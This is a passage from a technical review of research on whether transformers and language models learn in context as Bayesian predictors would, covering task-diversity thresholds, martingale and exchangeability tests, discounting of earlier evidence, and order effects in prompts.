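|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 0.007 | 0.049 | 100% |
| Mamba | 0.010 | 0.024 | 97.8% |
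| LSTM | 0.009 | 0.411 | 0.5% |
| Feed-forward network | 1.85 | 0.40 | chance |

Mamba, a more recent design than the LSTM, also reads a sequence step by step, with a memory whose updates depend on what it reads. It has no attention layers, yet it matched the transformer on one Bayesian task and beat it on the other. Only the plain feed-forward network failed throughout. Attention is clearly useful for finding a stored item, but these results don't show that Bayesian prediction in general requires it. The log-loss argument gives no reason to expect attention to be necessary, since the argument applies to any predictor with enough capacity.

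The smallest errors in the paper call for some caution. The transformer used in the comparison had almost as many parameters as the one tuned for the hidden Markov task, but its error was about 650 times that of the tuned one. For the hidden Markov task, Agarwal and colleagues report an average KL divergence of 0.00011 nats and an average total variation distance (half the summed absolute differences between two sets of probabilities) of 0.018. These two figures cannot both be right, because a KL divergence that small implies a distance of at most about 0.007. The comparison between architectures does not depend on this level of precision, since the failures are errors of 0.4 bits or more.

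A transformer can closely match the correct posterior at its training length without having learned the updating rule. A variant of the hidden Markov transformer, with attention disabled in its top two layers, had an error of only 0.0016 bits at the training length of 20 observations. At 50 observations, its error was 1.79 bits, out of a possible 2.32 for a choice among five symbols.

Reuter, Rudner and colleagues (2025), in *Can Transformers Learn Full Bayesian Inference in Context?*, trained transformers to output the posterior over the parameters, rather than predictions as all the networks above do. According to Agarwal and colleagues, the results were comparable to those of exact methods that need a lot of computation. The tests included generalised linear models, which extend regression to outcomes such as counts, and latent factor models, which explain many measurements with a few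 hidden variables.

### Structure that the network has to discover

A Bayesian often predicts better than simpler predictors because it knows what all the sequences have in common. *Learning Source Structure* measures how much of this knowledge transformers learn in training. Its simplest test compares a transformer trained on coins whose chance of heads is either 0.2 or 0.8 with one trained on coins drawn from the flat prior. After three heads and a tail, a Bayesian with the two-coin prior gives heads a probability of 0.76, compared with 0.67 for a Bayesian with the flat prior. On coins with a bias of 0.2 or 0.8, the two-coin prior should save 2.290 bits over 256 flips relative to the flat prior. The transformer trained on those coins saved 2.293 bits relative to the other transformer, which matches the prediction to well within the standard error of 0.015.

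The test becomes harder when the common structure is hidden. In one version, each of 16 symbols stands for a pair of values, and the two values evolve independently, one with two possible states and the other with eight. The code that assigns symbols to pairs changes with every sequence, so the network has to work it out from the symbols alone. The researchers measured regret, the extra loss per symbol compared with a predictor that knows the true parameters:

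| Predictor | Regret after 1,024 symbols (bits) |
|---|---|
| Bayesian who knows that the symbols encode pairs | 0.038 |
| Bayesian who ignores the pairs | 0.124 |
| Two-layer transformers (two runs) | 0.143 and 0.134 |
| Eight-layer transformers with four times the training data (two runs) | 0.040 and 0.040 |

The smaller networks did slightly worse than a Bayesian who did not know about the pairs, but the larger ones nearly matched the best possible predictor.

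*When Does Depth Matter For In-Context Learning?* (Raj and Reddy, 2026) partly explains why depth helps with some priors. It analyses simplified transformers in which the examples can exchange only a limited amount of information. If the prior over regression weights is Gaussian, the results from earlier layers don't affect which information is worth collecting next, and a single layer can do as well as many. If the prior is a tree of broad categories that divide into finer ones, a network does better by first identifying the broad category and then using it to select which information to collect. Trained networks behaved as the theory predicted.

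The strongest evidence in *Learning Source Structure* comes from data that differ from the training data, because a Bayesian should fail on them in specific ways. The researchers trained a transformer on 64 symbols with a known code, then scrambled the symbols. A Bayesian that does not know about the scrambling keeps using the old code, so its regret never falls to zero. In one setting, the theoretical limit was 2.24 bits per symbol. After 1,024 symbols, the Bayesian's regret was 2.30 bits and the transformer's was 2.31.

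In another test, the probabilities governing one or both of the paired values changed partway through the sequence. Two changes should add twice as much regret as one, or 0.345 bits, and the transformer's additional regret was 0.350 bits. This match is weaker evidence, because any predictor that handles the two values separately and in the same way would show the doubling.

A more demanding test examined predictions made just after a symbol appears for the first time, when the sequence contains no record of what tends to follow it. A Bayesian predictor can still use what followed other symbols, but only if the source gives all symbols some tendencies in common. Transformers trained on such sources used this information, while those trained on sources without common tendencies predicted almost uniformly. In the hardest setting, a predictor that relied on raw symbol counts did 0.211 bits worse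 than the Bayesian predictor, while the transformer did 0.012 bits worse.

These results would be hard to explain if the networks had only learned to match the Bayesian's average loss. But they cover only networks with at most 26 million parameters and 64 symbols.

### What happens when the list of training tasks is fixed

In most of these experiments, the training program drew new parameters for every sequence. Suppose it instead draws only two coins from the flat prior, with biases of 0.3 and 0.6, and generates all the training sequences from them. The best predictor under log loss then gives each coin a prior probability of one half. After three heads and a tail, this predictor gives heads a probability of 0.55, compared with 0.67 for the flat-prior learner.

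For a new coin with a bias of 0.9, the predictor whose prior includes only two coins never gives heads a probability above 0.6, however many flips there are, while the flat-prior predictor approaches 0.9. Both follow Bayes' rule exactly, and researchers call the first the memorising predictor and the second the generalising predictor.

*Pretraining Task Diversity and the Emergence of Non-Bayesian In-Context Learning for Regression* (Raventós, Paul and colleagues, 2023) studied whether a transformer learns a memorising predictor or a generalising one. The tasks were noisy linear regressions with eight inputs. For each network, the researchers drew a fixed list of weight vectors from a Gaussian and used only those vectors in training. The memorising predictor averages the listed vectors, giving the most weight to those that fit the examples best. The generalising predictor is ridge regression,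 the Bayesian answer for Gaussian weights.

Networks trained on short lists of tasks memorised those tasks. Above a certain number of tasks, called the task-diversity threshold, the networks' predictions matched ridge regression instead, even though every training sequence came from the list and memorising it would have given a lower training loss.

Panwar and colleagues repeated the experiment with lists of two to about a million tasks. By the end of training, networks trained on up to 64 tasks matched the memorising predictor, those trained on 4,096 or more matched ridge regression, and those trained on 128 to 2,048 matched neither. Partway through training, the networks in this last group had matched ridge regression on new tasks, but they later lost that ability, a pattern known as transient generalisation.

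The numbers depend on the network and its training. In a two-layer network that Aswadi and colleagues trained on similar regression problems, transient generalisation was clearest at 32 tasks. The overall pattern also appears with other kinds of functions. Panwar and colleagues trained networks on functions built from ten terms chosen from a set of 55, giving about 29 billion possible combinations. As the number of combinations in training rose from 10 to 5,000, the networks got better at combinations they had never seen and worse at those they had trained on.

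### Bayesian relative to which prior?

The term "non-Bayesian" in the title of Raventós and colleagues' paper is accurate relative to one prior, under which only 4,096 weight vectors are possible. A Bayesian with that prior gives every other vector a probability of zero, and no evidence can raise it. The networks past the threshold don't behave that way, so their prior is not the one the log-loss argument predicts.

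But ridge regression is itself Bayesian, with the Gaussian from which the researchers drew the training tasks as its prior. The network saw this Gaussian only through 4,096 draws. A statistician shown the same draws would probably also conclude that they came from a smooth distribution and that the next task could be new. The experiment therefore refutes the claim that a transformer's prior must equal the exact distribution of its training tasks, but the transformer may still update by Bayes' rule from some other prior.

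That weaker claim would be empty if researchers could choose the prior after seeing the predictions. Here they could not, because the Gaussian prior was part of the design and ridge regression with the known noise level has no adjustable parameters. The match is therefore evidence, but about a prior that researchers could not have identified from the log-loss argument alone.

The difference could matter for a judge whose developer has an unusual standard of acceptance. A judge that generalises can learn the new standard from demonstrations, but one that behaves like a memorising predictor will interpret them as the closest standard it knows from training, and more demonstrations won't fully correct the mistake. Small regression networks can do either, depending on how varied their training tasks are and how long they are trained, so we can't infer from their results which to expect from a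 language model.

### A trade-off between loss and complexity

Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, argue that we should expect the threshold if training itself works somewhat like Bayesian inference. The memorising predictor fits the training data better but is more complex, because it has to store every task. If training favours simple predictors until enough evidence accumulates against them, a network should generalise first and memorise later.

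They turned this idea into a formula for the log-odds of the memorising predictor over the generalising one:

η = γ N^(1−α) ΔL − log 2 × (K_M^β − K_G^β)

Here N is the number of training steps, and ΔL is how much lower the memorising predictor's average loss on the training tasks is than the generalising predictor's. K_M and K_G are the complexities of the memorising and generalising predictors, which the researchers estimated by compressing the code and data needed to run each one. They fitted the constants α, β and γ to the networks' behaviour. The formula converts η into a probability and uses it to weight the average of the two predictors' answers.

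Early in training, N is small, so the complexity term dominates and the network generalises. As N grows, the loss term catches up and the network starts to memorise. The two are equally weighted when η is zero, which happens at

N* = [log 2 × (K_M^β − K_G^β) / (γ ΔL)]^(1/(1−α))

A longer list makes memorising more complex, and it can shrink the advantage in loss, because many stored tasks begin to resemble a continuous distribution. Both changes delay the crossover. If α were 0.5, doubling the ratio inside the brackets would make the crossover come four times later. For a long list, the crossover could come long after any practical training run would end, and the result would look like a permanent threshold.

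Wurgaft and colleagues tested the formula on linear regression, a classification task, and draws from urns with several types of ball. They fitted the three constants to some combinations of training time and list length, then predicted the networks' outputs for others. They repeated this for 72 sets of conditions, each with 11 training runs. On average, the formula explained 97% of the variance in the networks' regression outputs, matched 92% of their classifications, and had a rank correlation of 0.97 with their urn predictions. The predicted crossover times also grew faster than the number of tasks, as they did in the real networks.

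This account led to a disagreement about the threshold. Raventós and colleagues had claimed that, past the threshold, further training only brings a network closer to ridge regression. Wurgaft and colleagues found that networks trained on 256 or 512 regression tasks moved closer to both ridge regression and the memorising predictor, but faster towards the memorising one. They think such networks would eventually memorise, though none had done so after 100,000 steps. It is therefore unsettled whether the threshold is a real boundary or a very slow crossover.

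Part of the formula's accuracy comes from the choice of predictors. In many conditions, a network behaves almost exactly like one of the two, so the formula mainly has to locate the boundary between them. It does this well, with correlations of 0.98 or more between its weights and the networks' measured positions. It explains less about why complexity is penalised as heavily as it is. The fitted constant β falls as the network gets wider, so it partly describes the network and not just the predictors. In three classification conditions, the complexity estimate worked poorly, so the researchers multiplied the generalising predictor's code size by five. With a constant learning rate, the networks stopped short of full memorisation, which the formula doesn't predict. The fits also use only prompts from the listed tasks, but the two predictors differ most on new tasks.

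The formula also differs conceptually from Bayesian inference, because its weights depend on training and stay the same throughout a prompt. In the example where the list has two coins with biases of 0.3 and 0.6, after ten heads in a row the memorising predictor gives heads a probability of 0.60 and the generalising predictor gives 0.92. A network halfway between them would give 0.76. A Bayesian who started with even odds on whether the coin was listed or new would by then be 97% sure that it was new, and would give 0.91.

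The fixed average also violates exchangeability, since it gives heads-then-tails a probability of 0.198 and tails-then-heads 0.195. So if the formula is correct, a network near the crossover averages two Bayesian predictors but is not exactly Bayesian under any prior over coins. Networks well to either side of the crossover would be much closer to exactly Bayesian.

### Reading the posterior from generated continuations

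Most of these comparisons rely on predictions, but different posteriors can produce the same predictions. Aswadi and colleagues illustrate this with a regression on two inputs, where the only example has inputs (1, 1) and output 1. A Gaussian prior gives a posterior with one peak, at weights of (0.5, 0.5). A prior under which many weights are likely to be close to zero gives a posterior with the same mean but two peaks, near (1, 0) and (0, 1). For a new input of (1, −1), both posteriors predict a mean output of 0, so comparing mean predictions would not distinguish them. However, the most likely outputs are near 0 under the Gaussian posterior and near 1 or −1 under the other.

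With coin flips, the predicted probabilities for the next flip reveal only the posterior mean. Predictive Monte Carlo recovers the rest of the posterior from long invented continuations, as described earlier. Aswadi and colleagues first tried it on a two-layer transformer trained on coins from the flat prior. They gave it a prompt of 32 flips with 5 ones and 27 zeros, for which the exact posterior is Beta(1+5, 1+27), or Beta(6, 28), with a mean of 0.176 and a standard deviation of 0.064.

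The researchers had the network generate 1,000 separate continuations of this prompt, each 450 flips long, and recorded the share of ones in each completed sequence of 482 flips. An exact Bayesian should produce shares with a standard deviation of about 0.062, slightly below that of the posterior because the runs are finite and contain the same 32 real flips. A learner certain that the probability was 6/34 would produce shares with a standard deviation of only about 0.017.

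The transformer's shares closely followed Beta(6,28). When the researchers started from an empty prompt, the shares were spread almost evenly between 0 and 1, like the flat prior used in training. So this network's prior and posterior were both approximately right.

Predictive Monte Carlo also uses only next-token predictions, but it samples them after many different sequences. Together, these predictions determine the prior if they are exchangeable.

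Aswadi and colleagues then applied the method to networks trained on fixed lists of tasks. For linear regression and for urns with 12 types of ball, the implied prior of a network trained on eight tasks matched the list. When the prompt came from a listed task, the network's implied posterior matched the memorising predictor's. Longer lists moved the implied posteriors towards the generalising predictor's, and these posteriors also showed transient generalisation. The results were similar but less exact for Markov chains with ten states, where a network with about 100,000 parameters had to infer 90 unknown probabilities.

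In the urn experiment, the shift from memorising to generalising was visible in the posteriors but not in the predictions for prompts of 16 balls. The researchers note that the networks behave more like the memorising predictor at early positions. The networks may therefore not apply the same prior throughout a sequence.

The method also gave one result that remains ambiguous. When the regression network trained on eight tasks received examples from a new task, its implied posterior matched neither predictor. The network may actually have had a third posterior, or its predictions may have been too far from exchangeable, even over long sequences, for the continuations to represent a posterior at all. Aswadi and colleagues could not tell which explanation was right, because there is no practical test of the necessary conditions.

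The same doubt applies to TabPFN, a much larger prior-data fitted network that makes predictions from tables of data. Nagler and Rügamer (2025), cited by Aswadi and colleagues, found that TabPFN violates the martingale property. Ng and colleagues (2026) found that it also violates a weaker version of the property. Yet the intervals they built from its continuations to estimate unknown quantities contained the true values about as often as they should have.

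## Do large language models update on numerical evidence as Bayes' rule requires?

Large language models are trained on much more varied data than the small networks. That data includes homework answers, program code and stories about gamblers, and nobody knows what prior over coins a model learns from it. Researchers can still test how the model updates, either by supplying so many flips that the prior hardly matters or by checking properties that hold under any prior. Falck and colleagues did both. In one of their experiments, with 50 observed flips, replacing a flat prior with Beta(1,11) changed the range of acceptable results by only about 0.0001.

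### Testing for drift in generated flips

Falck and colleagues told each model that the data were independent tosses of a coin with an unknown bias, then listed 20, 50 or 100 tosses as ones and zeros. The model continued the list, and the researchers collected 200 continuations for each setting. If the model has the martingale property, its own tosses should not change its forecast on average. The first statistic looks for such a change:

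T₁ = mean of the first halves of the continuations − mean of the second halves

A negative value means that ones became more common as the model read more of its own output. The second statistic is

T₂ = average of (zᵢ₊₁ − zᵢ₊ₖ) zᵢ

where zᵢ is the i-th generated toss. Because zᵢ is zero unless the toss was a one, T₂ compares how often ones occur immediately after a one with how often they occur k places after it. For a Bayesian the two rates are equal. After three ones and a zero, a flat-prior learner that generates another one gives ones a probability of 5/7 at the next position and at every later position. A model that avoided streaks, as people do when they make up coin flips, could keep the overall share of ones steady and pass the first test, but it would fail the second.

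Even a perfect Bayesian would not score exactly zero on a finite sample, so the researchers simulated continuations from a Bayesian with a flat prior and checked whether each model's scores fell within the simulated range. For a fair coin, T₁ should usually be within about 0.014 of zero for continuations of 100 tosses and within about 0.028 for continuations of 25. Passing on short continuations is therefore weaker evidence than passing on long ones.

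### What Falck and colleagues found

Most models passed the coin tests when the continuation was half as long as the data. The main exceptions were GPT-4, which failed for coins with biases of 0.3 and 0.5, and the smaller of two GPT-3 models. Failures were more common when the continuation was twice as long. The researchers could test continuations ten times as long as the data only on Llama 2 and Mistral, and in those the share of ones kept rising.

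A small chance of error at each toss can explain the failures on long continuations. Suppose the model has a 1% chance at each toss of ceasing to treat the list as independent flips. This would affect 22% of continuations with 25 tosses and 63% of those with 100. Falck and colleagues accept that any approximate learner will eventually go wrong in this way, and they give more weight to short continuations. A model can still update well on 50 observed tosses even if it drifts when generating 100 of its own.

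With other data, the models departed from Bayesian behaviour even in short continuations. When they continued a list of 100 draws from a normal distribution with mean −1 and variance 1, every model except GPT-3.5 drifted clearly. GPT-3.5 generated numbers with a variance of 0.71, which is too low. The prompt gave the variance as 1, so a Bayesian's predictions should have a variance slightly above 1, to allow for uncertainty about the mean. In a third experiment, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 both failed on patient records in which 70% of patients with a fever and 30% of those without one had a certain disease.

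The researchers also checked whether the models became more certain at the right rate. They computed the share of ones in each continuation and measured the range containing the middle half of these shares. For a Bayesian, this range shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, so quadrupling the number of observed tosses, n, should halve it. It shrank too slowly for Llama 2 and GPT-3.5, while Mistral and the largest GPT-3 model came closer to the Bayesian rate. An unusual prior can't explain the GPT-3.5 result. The model's range was too narrow after few tosses, which would require a strong prior close to the true bias, but such a prior would not make the range too wide after many.

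GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the only instruction-tuned models in the study, generally did worst. This fits the losses that Sorensen and colleagues later measured, although these two models differ from the others in more than their tuning. After Falck and colleagues trained the smaller GPT-3 model on the task itself, using 10,000 sequences of coin tosses, it came closer to satisfying the martingale property but still failed some tests.

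### Tests on newer models

All of these models date from 2023 or earlier. *From Drift to Coherence* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) applied the martingale test to Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo-3-7B, using multiple-choice questions instead of coins. Each model answered the same question repeatedly, with all its earlier answers in its context. The average probabilities of the options shifted over roughly the first five answers and then levelled off.

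This is nearly the reverse of the pattern with coins, where the early tosses were fine and the later ones drifted. One likely reason is that the coin prompts started with dozens of real tosses, while the multiple-choice prompts contained no answers at first. A steady average is also a weak test of the martingale property because, as Kim and colleagues acknowledge, it is necessary but not sufficient.

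The early drift lowered accuracy. On a set of commonsense questions, Llama-3.1-8B was right 78% of the time when asked once, but only 50% when the researchers took its answer from the long run. Starting the run with five independently sampled answers removed most of the drift and brought accuracy back to 78%. This fix did not always improve calibration, the match between a model's probabilities and how often it is right. Calibration error fell on two sets of questions but rose from 0.13 to 0.20 on the commonsense set, so a model can become more consistent with itself while becoming less well calibrated.

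*Evaluating the Use of Large Language Models as Synthetic Social Agents* (Madden, 2025) advises researchers who simulate survey respondents with language models to sample each respondent separately and keep earlier simulated answers out of the prompt.

A more direct test compares a model's forecasts with the exact posterior after each flip. *BayesBench* (Samanta, Magesh and colleagues, 2026) did this for seven Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models with 3 to 70 billion parameters. The forecasts usually moved in the right direction, but those of the smaller models stayed too close to one half and those of the larger models often went too far towards 0 or 1. The smaller models also gave visibly different forecasts depending on whether the flips arrived one per message or all in one prompt, whereas a Bayesian's forecasts would be the same either way.

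The models may have overshot partly because of what the prompt asked. It told them to predict the next flip by choosing heads or tails, and the best guess for a coin that lands heads 75% of the time is always heads. A model trained to give the best answer could put nearly all its probability on heads and still have a sensible estimate of the coin's bias. The same problem applies to a judge that answers Yes or No, because the probability it assigns to the word "Yes" need not equal the probability that the answer deserves acceptance.

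### Stated biases and observed flips

In *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*, Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025) reached a more favourable conclusion. They read the probabilities of "heads" and "tails" directly from a range of open models. Before seeing any flips, every model favoured heads. Stating the coin's bias in the prompt barely changed this in models without instruction tuning, which still gave heads a probability of roughly 60–80% whatever the stated bias. Instruction-tuned models did slightly better, mainly when the stated chance of heads was 0% or 100%.

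Actual flips had much more effect. Three were enough for a large improvement, although some error remained after 100. Gupta and colleagues conclude that the models update in a broadly Bayesian way and that most of their errors come from poor priors. But a Bayesian who trusts a statement that the coin lands heads 20% of the time should predict 0.2 straight away, so ignoring the statement is a failure to use evidence that a poor prior doesn't explain.

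Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Future*, found that this failure depends on how the researcher asks. They tested nine open models with 8 to 397 billion parameters. In Llama-3.1-8B, raising the share of heads in a list of 64 flips by 10 percentage points raised the probability of heads on the next flip by 7.4 points. Raising a stated rate by the same amount raised that probability by only 0.1 points.

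The pattern reversed when Li and colleagues asked how many heads to expect in the next 100 tosses. In the three smallest models, the estimate rose by 5 to 10 points when the stated rate rose by 10 points, but by only 0.2 to 3.2 points when the share of heads in the list rose by the same amount. An exact Bayesian would answer both questions from a single posterior, which these models do not appear to do.

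### Discounting older flips

Gupta and colleagues also looked at how much weight individual flips received. They gave the models 100 flips from a coin whose chance of heads fell from 75% to 25% halfway through, and fitted a variant of the usual update. An ordinary Beta prior keeps running counts of heads (a) and tails (b). The variant multiplies both counts by a discount factor γ before adding each new flip:

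a ← γa + 1 for heads, or γa for tails

b ← γb + 1 for tails, or γb for heads

The predicted probability of heads is still a/(a + b). When γ is 1, this is exact Bayesian updating for a fixed coin. When γ is smaller, a flip from k steps ago counts as only γᵏ of a flip, and the total count levels off at 1/(1 − γ), which is in effect the number of flips the learner remembers. The best fits were as follows:

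| Model | Best-fitting γ | Flips remembered |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 0.91 | 11.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.88 | 8.4 |
| Phi-2 | 0.88 | 8.2 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.69 | 3.2 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.49 | 2.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.47 | 1.9 |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 0.33 | 1.5 |
| Gemma-2-2B-Instruct | 0.31 | 1.4 |

According to Gupta and colleagues, instruction tuning generally lowers γ, but it did so in only two of the three pairs in the table.

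These differences matter a great deal for short lists. After three heads and a tail, a flat-prior Bayesian gives heads a probability of 0.67 in any order. With a γ of 0.88, the probability is 0.65 if the tail came last and 0.72 if it came first. With a γ of 0.47, it is 0.44 if the tail came last and 0.92 if it came first. A judge that treated the verdicts in its prompt this way could accept or reject the same item depending on which demonstration came last.

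Discounting is reasonable if the coin may be changing. If you think its bias drifts slightly between flips, then before each new flip you should keep roughly the same best guess but become less sure of it. Multiplying both counts by γ does this, because Beta(γa, γb) has the same mean as Beta(a, b) but a wider spread. You can then apply Bayes' rule to the next flip as usual. Ten flips after the change in Gupta and colleagues' experiment, a Bayesian who assumed a fixed coin would still estimate the probability of heads at 0.66 on average. A learner with a γ of 0.88 would estimate it at 0.39, much closer to the true 0.25.

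If the coin's bias is fixed, though, discounting discards useful evidence. For a fair coin, the forecast of a learner with a γ of 0.88 keeps fluctuating around one half with a standard deviation of about 0.13, however long the sequence. This adds about 0.05 bits per flip to the learner's expected log loss. The learner can also assign different probabilities to different orders of the same flips, which violates exchangeability.

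Gupta and colleagues fitted γ on a coin whose bias changed, so their results don't show how much these models discount earlier flips when the bias is fixed. A model might weight all flips equally until it detects a change. *Large Language Models as Discounted Bayesian Filters* (2025) also reports discount factors below 1, but again for changing processes.

The discounting is also hard to reconcile with the claim that most errors come from poor priors. With a γ of 0.88, the initial counts retain about three millionths of their weight after 100 flips. If that γ also applied to a fixed coin, the prior could not explain errors that remained after 100 flips. Constant fluctuation in the model's estimate would be a better explanation.

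Li and colleagues ran a test that comes closer to measuring discounting for a fixed coin. They listed 64 flips, added 16 new ones, and compared how strongly the model's prediction depended on each set. An exact Bayesian would give the 64 old flips the same weight as 64 new ones. The nine models gave them the weight of 20 to 53 new ones. If steady discounting were the only cause, this would imply a γ between about 0.967 and 0.995, which is much milder discounting than the values in the table represent.

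But discounting can't be the only cause. When the prompt gave only the totals for the 64 flips, with no order to favour, the models gave those flips the weight of anywhere from 9 to 151 new ones. The largest models did no better than the smallest. Results improved when a reasoning step first wrote out the counts. The 64 flips then had the weight of 58 to 67 new ones, whether the prompt gave the totals or the full sequence. However, the model followed the written counts even when they were wrong.

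### Why the martingale test misses discounting

The discounted update satisfies the martingale property. If p is the current forecast and z is the next flip, coded as 1 for heads and 0 for tails, the forecast changes by

(z − p) / (γ(a + b) + 1)

When the learner generates the flip from its own forecast p, z equals 1 with probability p, so the forecast doesn't change on average. Once the counts level off, the forecast moves a fraction 1 − γ of the way toward each new flip. A γ of 0.9 gives the learner described earlier, which moves a tenth of the way each time. Statisticians call this method exponential smoothing, and *A probabilistic view on predictive constructions for Bayesian learning* (2022) gives it as an example of prediction that has the martingale property but isn't exchangeable.

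So the two main findings are about different faults. A model that only discounted older flips would pass both of Falck and colleagues' martingale tests, so discounting doesn't explain the drift they found. The models that passed on short continuations may still have been discounting, because Falck and colleagues shuffled the observed flips before generating each continuation, and any effect of their order would have averaged out.

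### The price of order effects in log loss

Chlon and colleagues accept that language models are not exactly Bayesian. Their reply is that researchers should measure how much log loss order effects cause, and they give a formula for separating this loss from other errors. Let b be the Bayesian reference prediction, q_g the model's prediction when the examples come in order g, and q̄ the average of its predictions over all the orders. Then

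average over g of KL(b ‖ q_g) = KL(b ‖ q̄) + J

where

J = E_b[log q̄(y) − average over g of log q_g(y)]

and E_b averages over outcomes y drawn from b. The term J is the ordering cost. It is never negative, because the logarithm of an average is at least as large as the average of the logarithms. If the order has no effect on the predictions, J is zero.

The learner with a γ of 0.47 shows how the two parts of the loss can differ. When the tail comes first, second, third or last among the three heads, the learner predicts heads with probability 0.92, 0.86, 0.73 or 0.44. The average of these predictions is 0.74, close to the reference of 0.67. A prediction from a single order loses 0.18 bits on average relative to the reference. Averaging the predictions over all four orders would reduce the loss to 0.02 bits, so nearly all of it, 0.16 bits, is due to order.

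Chlon and colleagues tested the 7- and 14-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5 on coin flips written as ones and zeros. After 256 flips, the smaller model's loss was 0.020 bits higher than the Bayesian reference's, and the larger model's was 0.011 bits higher. With four symbols instead of two, the gaps were 0.039 and 0.022 bits. A learner with a discount factor γ of 0.88 would have a gap of about 0.05 bits on the coin task, so these models cannot have been discounting that heavily.

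Averaging over orders reduced the divergence on the coin task to about 0.002 and 0.001 bits. The researchers computed this KL divergence in the opposite direction, so the two sets of figures are not strictly comparable, but order effects probably account for most of the loss.

They also tested whether the smaller model uses an internal count of the flips, since a successful probe alone would not show that it does. They copied a small part of the activations from a prompt with one count into a prompt with a different count. In one late layer, this moved the prediction 88% of the way to the value for the first prompt. Random changes of the same size had almost no effect. This is good evidence that the model's forecast depends on something like a count, but a frequency rule would need a count just as a Bayesian rule would.

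### Where order sensitivity comes from

One source of order effects is positional encoding, the information a transformer receives about each token's position in the text. Chlon and colleagues restarted the position numbers in each of 16 examples given to Qwen2.5-7B, without changing the model's weights or the text of the prompt. The model then received each token's position within its example, but not the example's position in the list. The variance of its predictions across different orders of the examples fell by a factor of 21.

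However, the predictions became slightly worse. The log loss rose from 0.616 to 0.636, probably because such position numbers had not occurred in training. In a second task, the first example determined the answer, so an exact Bayesian would have used position as evidence. The same change raised the log loss on that task from 0.12 to 0.66.

The researchers then trained small transformers from scratch on coin flips, using one of four kinds of positional encoding or none. Without positional encoding, order had no measurable effect. The design guaranteed this result, because the networks pooled information from all positions in a way that ignores order unless an encoding is present.

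In the networks with positional encoding, predictions did depend on order, but the resulting variance was at most about a millionth, thousands of times smaller than in Qwen2.5-7B. Positional encoding therefore allows order effects but does not by itself make them large. A network trained only on independent flips learns to nearly ignore position, which is much less likely to happen in a model trained on ordinary text, where position usually matters.

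Order can also matter because most language models use causal attention, which lets each token draw only on earlier ones. *Lost in the Prompt Order* (2026) identifies this as the main reason multiple-choice accuracy depends on prompt layout. If a passage comes after the answer options, the model processes the options without information from the passage and often falls back on its prior preference among them. In a list of demonstrations, the model likewise processes each one without information from those that follow.

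Changing a judge's positional encoding may not be enough to make it insensitive to the order of evidence. Recency effects are often attributed to rotary encodings, a common type of positional encoding, which are thought to weaken the influence of distant tokens. However, *Predictable Compression Failures* (2025), a study of how the order of evidence affects yes-or-no decisions, cites work by Barbero and colleagues warning that this explanation is incomplete.

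### How far the reply holds with few examples

Chlon and colleagues argue convincingly that violating exchangeability need not increase log loss much. Their evidence that the models are Bayesian in any more specific sense is weaker. After 256 flips, the observed frequency of ones predicted the models' forecasts as well as the Bayesian reference did. The result of 0.020 bits therefore shows that the models can estimate a frequency, which is much less demanding than following Bayes' rule.

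The two methods differ after four flips, where the Bayesian reference matched the models' forecasts better. The forecasts diverged from the reference by 0.011 bits for the smaller model and 0.019 for the larger, and the observed frequency was a worse match by more than 0.13 bits for both. But the frequency rule is a weak comparison, because all the flips were the same in about half of these short sequences and the rule then gave the other outcome a probability of zero. Adding one to each count before computing the frequency, which is the flat-prior Bayesian rule, reduced the gap to less than 0.02 bits. Chlon and colleagues did not include a discounted count, which would have been a more demanding comparison.

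The researchers also adjusted the models' forecasts before scoring them. They mixed 1% of a uniform distribution into every coin forecast to avoid infinite losses. They averaged the forecasts at four flips over many orders, whereas a judge normally sees one order. They also rescaled the probabilities of "0" and "1" to add up to 1. After four flips, the smaller model gave about 9% of its probability to other tokens, and counting that as an error would add at least 0.14 bits, more than ten times the reported divergence. The rescaling is fair for a judge whose developer compares only the probabilities of Yes and No, but the averaging hides the effect of order, which a judge's user would notice.

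A harder task produced much larger errors. Chlon and colleagues gave the smaller model pairs of digits related by a noisy straight line, and asked for the second digit of a new pair. After four examples, its predictions were closer to the full Bayesian answer than to a fitted line that ignored uncertainty about the slope. This supports the Bayesian account, because the Bayesian and fitted-line predictions differ only in their spread. But the model still lost 0.77 bits relative to the Bayesian answer, and 0.13 bits after 100 examples, so its predictions can be closer to the Bayesian answer than to the fitted line and still be far from both.

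The effect of ordering also varies widely between ordinary tasks. For Qwen2.5-7B, it was only 0.002 nats per question when the researchers shuffled the demonstrations on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, but 0.10 nats per token when they shuffled passages of evidence in factual questions. For Llama-3.1-8B, it was 0.01 nats per token on the same factual questions.

Even with a small extra loss, a judge's probabilities could change substantially when its examples are reordered. Chlon and colleagues prove that the average squared difference between the predictions from two random orders is at most twice the average KL divergence in nats. An extra loss of 0.020 bits is 0.014 nats, so two orders could typically differ by up to about 0.17 in the probability of Yes, though the real differences may be smaller. This limit applies to the result after 256 examples. A judge with four demonstrations has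 far less evidence, so its verdict may be less stable.

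## Does the Bayesian account explain how models use labelled examples in ordinary language tasks?

Researchers have a correct forecast to compare with the model's when the task is predicting coin flips, but not when it is classifying film reviews. Studies of ordinary language tasks therefore change the demonstrations, for example by scrambling their labels or order, and record how the model's answers change. Most use classification tasks, in which the model gives each text one of a few labels.

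### Random labels

*Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* (Min, Lyu and colleagues, 2022) reports the best-known result of this kind. They took 16 demonstrations from each of 26 datasets and replaced every label with one drawn at random from the possible labels. They tested six models with 774 million to 175 billion parameters, using two methods of getting an answer from each. Scores fell by only 0 to 5 percentage points, with an average loss of 2.6 points in classification and 1.7 in multiple choice.

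Other changes usually lowered performance more. Replacing the demonstrations' texts with unrelated sentences lowered it by 3 to 16 points in most set-ups. When the models predicted labels directly, replacing the labels with random English words lowered it by 5 to 16 points. Min and colleagues concluded that a model may ignore the task its demonstrations define and use its "prior from pretraining" instead.

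An obvious Bayesian reading of this is that the model can already tell a good review from a bad one, and uses the demonstrations mainly to identify the task and its answer labels, "positive" and "negative". Wies, Levine and Shashua (2023) give some theoretical support for this reading in *The Learnability of In-Context Learning*. They prove that if the pretraining text is a mixture of hidden tasks, a model can learn those tasks efficiently from demonstrations, and they describe the process as identifying a task more than learning one.

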